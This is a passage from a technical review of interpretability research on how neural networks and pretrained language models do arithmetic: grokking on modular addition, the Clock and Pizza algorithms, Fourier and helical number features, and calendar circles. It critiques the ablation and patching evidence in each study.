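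Removing five frequencies reduced performance to chance, which would not happen with every model that answers correctly. A perfect look-up table, which gives one high score to the right answer and equal lower scores to the rest, has equal power at all 56 frequencies. Removing any five would shrink the right answer's lead by less than a fifth and leave every answer correct.

The four networks trained from other random weights behaved the same way. Removing their key frequencies raised their losses from about 2 · 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11. Keeping only those frequencies lowered the losses to about 6 · 10⁻⁸.

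Ablating output scores tests only the form of the network's answers, because no later layer uses the altered values. Removing directions from the MLP activations comes closer to testing the mechanism, but neither test removes a circle from the token embeddings.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned two of these ablations into measures that they could follow during training.

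- Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only a constant and the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It falls as the general method improves, even if memorised answers still interfere with it.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output scores lose only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should spread over many frequencies and survive this removal, so the excluded loss rises when the network stops relying on them.

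The two measures split grokking into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls with the training loss | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the ordinary training and test losses barely change, but the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the trigonometric method. Performance on unseen pairs improves suddenly only when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution. The four other networks went through the same phases. All five finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

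Both measures require the key frequencies, which the researcher knows only after training ends, so they are more useful for explaining a past transition than for predicting a future one. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this requirement by excluding each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest loss. They found that this gives broadly similar curves.

### Clock and Pizza

The same embedding circles can support more than one method of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary learned attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Both learned circles but seemed to use them differently.

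The Clock algorithm, the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues described, multiplies sines and cosines of the two inputs a and b and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the positions of a and b on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so it lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on the sum. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. These directions are opposite, but they are on the same line, and both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12.

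To read off the sum, the network has to treat the two ends of each line alike. Absolute values do this, through the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

With t = w(a + b)/2, the right-hand side is cos(w(a + b)). ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so this method doesn't need attention to multiply the inputs. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

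The method's weakness is the extra factor, which is close to zero when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs that come closest.

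### Testing which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues tested the embeddings with an ablation they call circle isolation. They replaced the embedding matrix with its projection onto two principal components at a time, which leaves a single circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. In the constant-attention network, accuracy on one circle was 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the learned-attention network, accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

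To classify many networks automatically, they defined two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to either input's embedding affects the output in the same way. If Q is the score of answer c, it is the average cosine similarity between

∂Q/∂e(a) and ∂Q/∂e(b)

over randomly chosen a, b and c. A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings has equal gradients and scores 100%. For the Clock formula, the similarity works out as cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

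Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference almost completely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues typically found values below 0.4 for Pizza and above 0.4 for Clock.

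| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | Learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with first six principal components | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

One sentence in Zhong and colleagues' paper calls Model A the typical Clock and Model B the typical Pizza. This must be a slip, because the metrics, formulas and figure captions all identify Model A as the Pizza.

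Distance irrelevance is a more informative metric than gradient symmetry for Model A. The model's constant attention treats both inputs alike, so its gradients may be symmetric largely because of the architecture.

Blending constant and learned attention in different proportions produced a fairly sharp switch between the two algorithms. Networks with more learned attention tended towards Clock, and wider networks needed a higher proportion of learned attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the rest had embeddings with other shapes, such as lines.

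Model A also shows that a visible circle may contribute little to accuracy. Its embeddings contain three more circles, on which pairs that are nearly opposite on a main circle lie close together. These extra circles could compensate for the Pizza algorithm's weakness on such pairs, but alone they give only 16.7% accuracy. The three main circles alone reach 99.7% according to a footnote, but 91.4% according to the main text, which appears to describe the same three.

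### A dispute over the distinction

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Models A and B use the same algorithm. They downloaded both models and collected the inputs to all MLP neurons that share a frequency. In each model, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc that comes from adding two positions on a circle. The Clock algorithm would produce a circle at this stage. The neurons in both models were also most active when a and b were close together.

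They support this with a theorem that assumes each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. The inputs form a disc if the two waves have the same phase, and a torus (the surface of a ring) if the phases are independent. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both models as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

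Model B's gradient symmetricity is 33%, well above the Clock formula's average of zero, which is consistent with the view that Model B is not a pure Clock. But the reply rests on the geometry of the neurons' inputs, while circle isolation measures the outputs, where Models A and B clearly differ. Part of the dispute is over whether two networks that begin the computation the same way but finish it differently use one algorithm or two. Both sides agree that the embeddings are circular, so finding a circle there isn't enough to determine how the network adds.

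### Masking attention in an LCG model

Tao and colleagues used ablation to test whether their one-layer model for modulus 2048 copies the low bits from the tokens it attends to most and needs the tokens it attends to more weakly for the high bits.

The first ablation masked every token except the one with the largest attention weight. The model could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones. When the two most-attended tokens were kept, copying improved, but predictions of the high bits remained poor. Both results fit the proposal that the model copies the low bits and predicts the high bits in different ways.

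The mask in this test could damage the high bits even if the masked tokens did not matter. If it is applied before the softmax, as attention masks usually are, the weights of the remaining tokens are scaled up to sum to 1, so the MLP receives an unusually strong signal from one or two tokens. Masking a similar share of the attention at other distances would be a useful comparison.

### Reading out one neuron at a time

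The MLP turns the collected information into a prediction. To see how, Tao and colleagues fixed one rule (a = 1589, c = 629) and one position, and ran the model from every starting number. Each hidden neuron was active only for some values of the next number, and these values recurred with a period specific to the neuron.

They then measured what each neuron contributes to the output:

1. Run the model on one fixed sequence and mask all the hidden neurons except one.
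2. Take the output of the MLP.
3. Project it onto the embedding matrix, which also scores the possible outputs in this model, to get one score for each number.

The scores from a single neuron form a regular pattern of peaks, and the peak at the correct number does not stand out. As more neurons are unmasked, their peaks reinforce each other at the correct number and the other peaks become relatively smaller. The cosines in modular addition combine similarly, although the patterns here have sharp spikes. The read-out leaves out the residual connection around the MLP, so it shows what the neurons contribute, not the model's full prediction.

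### Pruning heads tied to prime factors

In the four-layer model for unseen moduli, some first-layer heads group numbers by particular remainders. Tao and colleagues pruned these heads one at a time and measured the accuracy of each digit in the residue number system. If a head supplies remainders mod 3, for example, removing it should reduce accuracy on the base-3 digits but not on the others.

| Test modulus | Prune the mod 14 head | Prune the head for powers of two | Prune the mod 3 head |
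|---|---|---|---|
| 2352 = 2⁴ · 3 · 7² | Base-7 digits lost, others worse but above chance | Performance collapses | Clear damage, worst in the base-3 digit |
| 2048 = 2¹¹ | Marked damage, but some function remains | All bits lost | Little damage, and some bits improve |
| 1800 = 2³ · 3² · 5² | Not reported | Not reported | Base-3 digits drastically worse, others largely intact |

The mod 3 head provides the best evidence. Removing it hurts predictions of base-3 digits when the modulus is divisible by 3 but has little effect when the modulus is a power of two, so the damage depends on whether the task needs the remainder mod 3. Predictions of some bits improve when the head is removed, which suggests that it was adding irrelevant signals.

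The other controls are less conclusive. The mod 14 head also carries parity, since 14 is even, so it is also relevant to modulus 2048. Pruning the head for powers of two cannot show damage specific to base-2 digits at modulus 2048, because every digit there is a bit. At modulus 2352, Tao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the large number of base-2 digits. That would explain why the model gets the full number wrong, but not any loss of the base-3 and base-7 digits, which they measured separately. The head may also have a more general function.

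Tao and colleagues replaced each pruned head's output with its average over positions, dimensions and a sample of training sequences. They used this single number instead of zero to preserve the scale of the signal. However, the layer normalisation in standard GPT-style transformers subtracts the average across dimensions, so adding the same number to every dimension does not affect later layers. If their model has this normalisation, the replacement is equivalent to zeroing the head.

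### Patching the modulus

Another first-layer head attends to the largest numbers in the sequence, and Tao and colleagues proposed that it estimates the modulus. To test this, they ran the model on a sequence with modulus 1024 and patched the head's output into a run with modulus 2048 and the same multiplier, increment and starting number. The model then often predicted numbers below 1024. Patching other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never had this effect.

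The patching result is stronger evidence than ablation alone because the patch shifted the predictions in the expected direction instead of just making them worse. The two sequences are also closely matched. An LCG's low bits don't depend on its high bits, so each number in the modulus-1024 sequence is the corresponding number in the original sequence without its top bit.

The match allows a sharper test than the one Tao and colleagues describe. About half of the numbers in a modulus-2048 sequence are already below 1024, so the baseline for the share of low predictions is about 50%. If the patched model works correctly with modulus 1024, its prediction should be exactly 1024 less than the true next number whenever that number is 1024 or more. A model merely biased toward small numbers would not do this consistently.

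### Single-head ablations in the PCG model

Tao and Barkeshli removed each head in turn from the model they trained on a mixture of truncated LCGs and PCGs. They set the head's values to zero and measured the drop in accuracy at the 512th token.

Specialised heads appeared in the last three layers. In the final layer, removing head 0 or head 6 substantially reduced accuracy on truncated LCGs but barely affected accuracy on XSLRR, a PCG that rotates its output. Removing head 3 or head 5 showed the reverse pattern. These opposite effects can't be explained by accuracy on one generator being more sensitive to ablation overall.

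Tao and Barkeshli's evidence for the bit clusters in the token embeddings comes from PCA, and they did not ablate the clusters. Their head ablations do not test the clusters either, because the 18 clusters appear in a model trained only on XSLRR and not in the mixed model. They leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

A direct test would remove the first two principal components from the XSLRR model's embeddings. These account for about 9% of the variance, so the control would remove other components that account for the same total. If accuracy fell equally in both cases, the model might need the first two components only to tell tokens apart, not to represent zeros and runs.

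### Controls that make an ablation convincing

Almost any network gets worse if enough of it is missing, so a drop in performance needs a comparison. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random components of matched size and checking behaviours that the part should not affect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states. The studies of small arithmetic models ran some of these controls:

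| Study | Keep only the claimed part | Unrelated parts | Random parts of equal power | Specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Yes | The other 51 frequencies, one at a time | No | Not tested on another task |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, one or more circles | No | No | Errors at predicted values of a − b |
| Tao and colleagues | Top tokens and single neurons | Other heads, with mixed results | No | By digit |
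| Tao and Barkeshli | No | Every other head | No | By generator |

None of these papers reports a control matched for power. This matters for the modular-addition result because the 51 other frequencies have almost no power in the output scores, so removing them could hardly harm performance. The sixth frequency in the embedding matrix, which later layers seem not to use, would be a fairer control. Removing it from the embeddings should do little damage, while removing a key frequency of similar power should do much more.

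### Unnatural activations

An ablation can also cause damage by giving later layers inputs that did not occur in training. When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the attention heads, the loss rose to 24.3, five times the loss of a uniform guess. Missing information alone would not make the network so confident in wrong answers.

A successful intervention can still be misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but an unnatural activation can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

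Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. On a pronoun task, interventions along a learned direction succeeded mainly through the most visible kinds of planted pathway in 81% to 100% of cases. The distance between altered and natural activations did not reliably identify these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on dormant pathways, but in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did.

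Tao and colleagues' patching experiment carries less of this risk, because the inserted activation comes from a real run rather than from a training procedure that searched for one that would work. Small models also allow a better check. Liu and Chen limit later neurons to the range of values they take in normal runs with the same output, and see how much of the effect disappears. For addition modulo 113, a researcher can compute that range exactly from all 12,769 inputs. The check can miss unnatural combinations of activations in which each neuron stays within its range.

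### Compensation by other parts

Ablation can understate a component's importance when another component does the same job. Removing either one may have little effect, even though the network needs at least one of them. Barez and colleagues report that a proposed circuit typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that redundant pathways often make it hard for a circuit to pass strict tests of necessity.

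The trigonometric method for modular addition is redundant. Each cosine peaks at the correct answer, so an ideal network missing one key frequency would still answer every question correctly, but with a smaller margin over the other answers. Accuracy alone could therefore make each of the five frequencies look dispensable. The loss rises as the margin shrinks, and removing all five frequencies together shows that the network depends on them as a group. The LCG and PCG experiments removed heads only one at a time, so a head that looks unimportant there may have a duplicate.

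## Periodic number features in pretrained language models

A researcher who trains a small network to add modulo 113 knows its only task and what a correct method would look like. But a pretrained language model could add by any of several methods, or by a mixture, and its number tokens also serve for dates, prices and page numbers. Differences between tokenizers complicate the analysis further. GPT-2 has a single token for every number up to 520, GPT-J up to 361 and Llama 3 up to 999. All three split longer numbers into pieces, while Gemma 2 gives every digit its own token. Round numbers are also common in ordinary text, which can produce Fourier spikes in the embeddings without any arithmetic. Most of the studies below therefore use small numbers and rely on interventions as well as spectra.

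### Spectra and remainders in released models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings of the integers 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The spectrum had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models had similar spectra.

Fu and colleagues later confirmed this finding, detecting spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers such as GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear), and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

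They also trained linear probes on the single-token numbers of eight released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. For the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, Cohen's kappa was above 98% in every model. Other remainders varied much more:

| Model | Parameters | Mod 3 | Mod 4 | Mod 7 | Mod 8 | Mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | −3.5% | 64.5% | −9.4% | 36.9% | −6.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | −10.4% | 77.6% | −12.8% | 32.0% | −8.7% |
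| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3B | 34.3% | 95.7% | −7.1% | 29.9% | −2.9% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8B | 99.4% | 96.8% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 73.7% | 98.8% | −10.1% | 53.6% | −1.1% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7B | 48.5% | 84.0% | −8.1% | 41.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 99.8% | 82.0% | −10.2% | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 98.8% | 98.4% | 84.4% | 95.4% | 92.0% |

The scores for powers of two show how far these embeddings are from a full binary code. At T = 4, every model beats the 33% that parity alone would give. At T = 8, perfect knowledge of n mod 4 would give 43%, and only DeepSeek-V3 scores far above that. A linear probe can therefore recover the lowest two bits of a number from most of the models' embeddings, but at most partial information about the third.

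Fu and colleagues suggest that the remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 become decodable in larger or newer models. Size alone does not explain this, since Mamba 2.8B does much better at T = 3 than Falcon-Mamba 7B. GPT-2, the smallest model, scores 99.9% at T = 10, compared with 85% for the larger transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens. The amount and kind of training text probably matter too.

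Classical word embeddings fell between the transformer and the LSTM. On the same 10 billion tokens, word2vec reached a kappa of 29% at T = 10, and a method based directly on co-occurrence counts reached 27%. In the transformer, Fourier power and probe accuracy rose smoothly throughout training, without the sudden transition seen in grokking.

### Numbers that span several tokens

Fu and colleagues also gave seven of the models longer numbers, up to 999,999, and probed the vector at the last token in a middle layer. Kappa was at least 96% for the remainders mod 2, 5, 10 and 100, and between 88% and 99% for the remainder mod 1000. It was near zero for the remainder mod 7.

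They describe this as a harder test, because the last token does not determine the number. For the Llama models, though, the last token does determine most of these remainders. Their tokenizer splits 123,456 into 123 and 456, so the second token is the remainder mod 1000, and the remainders mod 2, 5, 10 and 100 follow from it. Most numbers in the range have six digits, so a probe could score well even if the model never combined the two tokens. Fu and colleagues say the result extends to the remainder mod 10,000, which is better evidence because that remainder also depends on the last digit of the first token.

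The remainder mod 7 does require both tokens. Since 1000 is one less than a multiple of 7, 123,456 has the same remainder as 456 − 123 = 333, which is 4. But probes cannot recover the remainder mod 7 even from single-token numbers in these models, so their failure on two-token numbers is weak evidence about whether the models combine tokens. Štefánik and colleagues recovered the preceding token from the vector at the last one, which is more direct evidence that the models do.

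### Magnitude and remainders in GPT-2 XL

Zhou and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL adds by fine-tuning it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as short requests such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen problems correctly.

They then applied the model's output matrix to its intermediate vectors, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the predictions were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. The model therefore seems to approximate the sum first and refine it later.

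The same technique shows how much each attention or MLP layer adds to the score of each possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raises the scores of numbers that match 108 mod 5 and mod 10. Other layers raise the scores of numbers near 108. Averaged over the test set, the late MLP layers had strong components at both low and high frequencies, while the attention layers had them only at high frequencies.

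Zhou and colleagues numbered the frequencies so that component k has period 520/k, and they counted k ≥ 50 (periods of 10.4 or less) as high, which just includes period 10. When they kept only the component of period 2, the prediction had the right parity 99.6% of the time. When they kept only the component of period 520, the prediction was wrong about 96.5% of the time, but the predictions clustered around the right answer. As in modular addition, the model needs other frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from wrong ones nearby.

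To test whether the model needs these components, they filtered the output of every attention layer, every MLP layer or both. The filter replaces each output with the closest vector that contributes nothing to the number scores at the chosen frequencies. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

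Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer using low frequencies, while attention layers mainly compute remainders using high frequencies. The errors fit this account. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in attention, all the errors were smaller than 6.

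Comparisons within a row of the table are the fairest because they use the same filter. With 521 numbers, the high-frequency filter removes about 420 directions, while the low-frequency filter removes only about 100. Removing those 420 directions from the MLPs barely affects performance, so the number of directions removed doesn't fully explain the damage in the attention layers.

The last column shows that the roles of attention and MLP layers overlap. If the losses from filtering each were independent, removing high frequencies from both would leave accuracy at about 77%, and removing low frequencies from both would leave it at about 36%. The actual results are 27.1% and 5.9%. Each kind of layer can apparently make up for part of what the other has lost, so both must carry some information about size and some about remainders.

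Most of this evidence comes from a fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-J and Phi-2 four worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning them, and again found outputs dominated by periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Of the errors, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10, as were all those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal vectors were not available. The errors are weak evidence of Fourier features, because a model that adds digit by digit and gets one digit wrong would also be off by a multiple of 10.

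### Transplanted and hand-built embeddings

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL on the addition task from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy and had no high-frequency spikes in its embeddings or outputs. Its predictions were never off by more than 2, as expected if it had learned to approximate sums but not to compute remainders.

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54.0% accuracy when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained token embeddings, froze them and trained everything else from scratch, accuracy rose to 100%. The result held for five random seeds.

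The transplant shows that pretrained embeddings contain something very useful for addition, but it does not show that the spikes are responsible. The embeddings also encode the order and size of the numbers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed its inputs and score its outputs, so the transplant may have helped with both. A better control would remove the high-frequency components from the embeddings before transplanting them.

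Fourier spikes alone may not be enough for a model to learn addition quickly, since the model that Fu and colleagues pretrained on randomly drawn numbers had these spikes but learned addition slowly.

*FoNE* (2025), by Zhou and several of the same colleagues, builds Fourier features into the number embeddings by hand. According to Fu and colleagues, this improves arithmetic learning. The result is evidence that a network can do arithmetic with such features when it has them. It does not show that ordinary models use them, because the designers chose the encoding.

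### Fitting a helix

Periodic features with long and short periods can be part of a single geometric structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly, respectively.

In GPT-J, the vectors for single numbers had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 after the first layer. Their first principal component also rose almost linearly from 0 to 99. A line plus a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vector for a number a as a matrix C times the list

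a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ),

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With several circles that share one linear direction, the result is a generalised helix. They fitted it in three steps:

1. Use PCA to reduce the vectors to 100 dimensions.
2. Find the matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from the list, by linear regression.
3. Map the result back to the model's full vector space.

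They then tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a sum such as a′ + b, replaced the vector for a′ with the fitted vector for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. If the fit leaves out information the model uses, the score should rise less than with the real vector for a.

The alternative fits had about the same number of terms. One used only the circles, another used the powers of a up to the ninth, and a third used the first nine principal components of the actual vector. The table gives the largest rise across GPT-J's layers.

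| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Whole part of a/5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 · a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

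For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real vector's effect, compared with 73% for the principal components. The helix has one fewer effective term than it seems to, because the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. Removing the helix directions from the vector hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

The helix does worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation task, and on division it only matches the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors may have other structure that these tasks use.

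The evidence is stronger for the periodic components than for the linear one. On addition, the periodic components alone come within about 5% of the full helix, perhaps because the component with period 100 already encodes size. It completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so small, medium and large numbers lie on different parts of its circle.

That circle is also the least certain of the four. Any smooth ordering of the numbers produces slow waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in random order and found that it had no causal effect. This rules out the possibility that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything, but like other shuffling tests, it cannot distinguish a real period of 100 from a gradual curve, a problem that does not affect the shorter periods.

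### From two helices to a sum

The vector at the equals sign should contain the answer just before the model gives it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix in a + b, with only nine terms, fits this vector better at some layers than 27 principal components do, as measured by patching. They propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, and traced it through GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
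2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers, with help from a few attention heads.

The model relies mostly on a small fraction of its attention heads and MLP neurons to add. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these 20 heads mainly carry a and b, five pass the finished sum to the output, and four do some of both. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of the MLP neurons were fixed at their average values. Replacing the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

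This account qualifies the division of labour in the 2024 study. In GPT-J, the MLPs compute both the size of the sum and its remainders, and attention mostly moves information. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer adds to the answer scores, which does not show where the model first computed that information. The five late heads in GPT-J get the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it on, so by that measure they too would appear to compute remainders. Alternatively, the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL may work differently from GPT-J.

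Kantamneni and Tegmark did not show how the MLPs combine the helices. The Clock algorithm requires products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), which they were unable to isolate. Finding a helix for a + b does not show that the models use the Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm would also end with the sum on a circle. The evidence that these models represent the sum as waves is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they compute it. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because its MLPs have a different design.

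### Circles for weekdays and months

Weekdays and months are natural candidates for circular representations because they repeat in a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such structure without specifying it in advance. They also wanted to rule out apparent circles that are only two unrelated properties plotted against each other.

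They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it in one of two ways:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- **Mixture:** the parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Real vectors rarely meet either condition exactly, so two indices measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A circle that does not split into simpler parts should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

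Four equally common points on a circle fail this test. If the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at the corners of a square, their coordinates along axes parallel to its sides have the signs (+, +), (−, +), (−, −) and (+, −). The two signs are independent, so the separability index is zero, and the circle of period 4 is also a pair of yes-or-no features. Seven evenly spaced points cannot form such a grid at any rotation, so a circle of weekdays does not split this way.

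Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary items into clusters, reconstructed the vectors from one cluster at a time, and measured both indices on planes of neighbouring principal components. In GPT-2, the clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined indices. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

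The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to the first five principal components at the weekday or month token. They moved the token to another day's or month's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, and it usually worked better than replacing all five components. When they tried points across the circle's plane, including ones far from the circle itself, the angle largely determined Mistral's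 answer.

At layer 8, a circle learned from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts, and it transferred better to nearby layers. The autoencoder had not been trained on the calendar problems, so the circle was not an artefact of fitting a probe to them.

### Points between the weekdays

Mistral represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the model's vector for Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously, including times between the seven points.

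Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but reached a different conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle.

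One intervention used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the model's representation of the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the circle. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size along the time-of-day direction, outside the circle's plane, shifted the predicted time by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly later layers react to small changes in the vector. The reaction was weakest near the seven weekdays and stronger between them, so moving the vector steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the output in steps. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the vector towards the centre, along the radius through one of the two days, and did not fill the gaps between days.

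The findings don't undermine the interventions on whole weekdays, but they limit what a fitted curve can show. Weekdays take only seven values, so continuous quantities might behave differently. The same caution applies to the number helix, which passes through 3.5 between 3 and 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that whole numbers left out of the fit fell in the right places, but this is not evidence that the model treats the points between them as fractions.

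### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. A model that adds months on a circle would instead rotate from August by six twelfths of a turn and land directly on February.

The method learns a small subspace of the hidden vectors such that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. For months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, the same MLP, in layer 18, combined the inputs at the last token. A circular probe could not reliably find the answer's position on the month or weekday circle until layers 22 to 25.

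Feucht and colleagues then patched the sum from one kind of task into another. When they inserted the subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a month problem, the model tended to answer February. When they instead inserted the subspace from a month problem into an addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. It also distinguished problems whose sums were 3 and 15, although both give March and adding modulo 12 would have removed the difference.

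When Llama got problems such as "twenty months after October" wrong, patching showed that it had still computed the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time but failed to convert it to a month.

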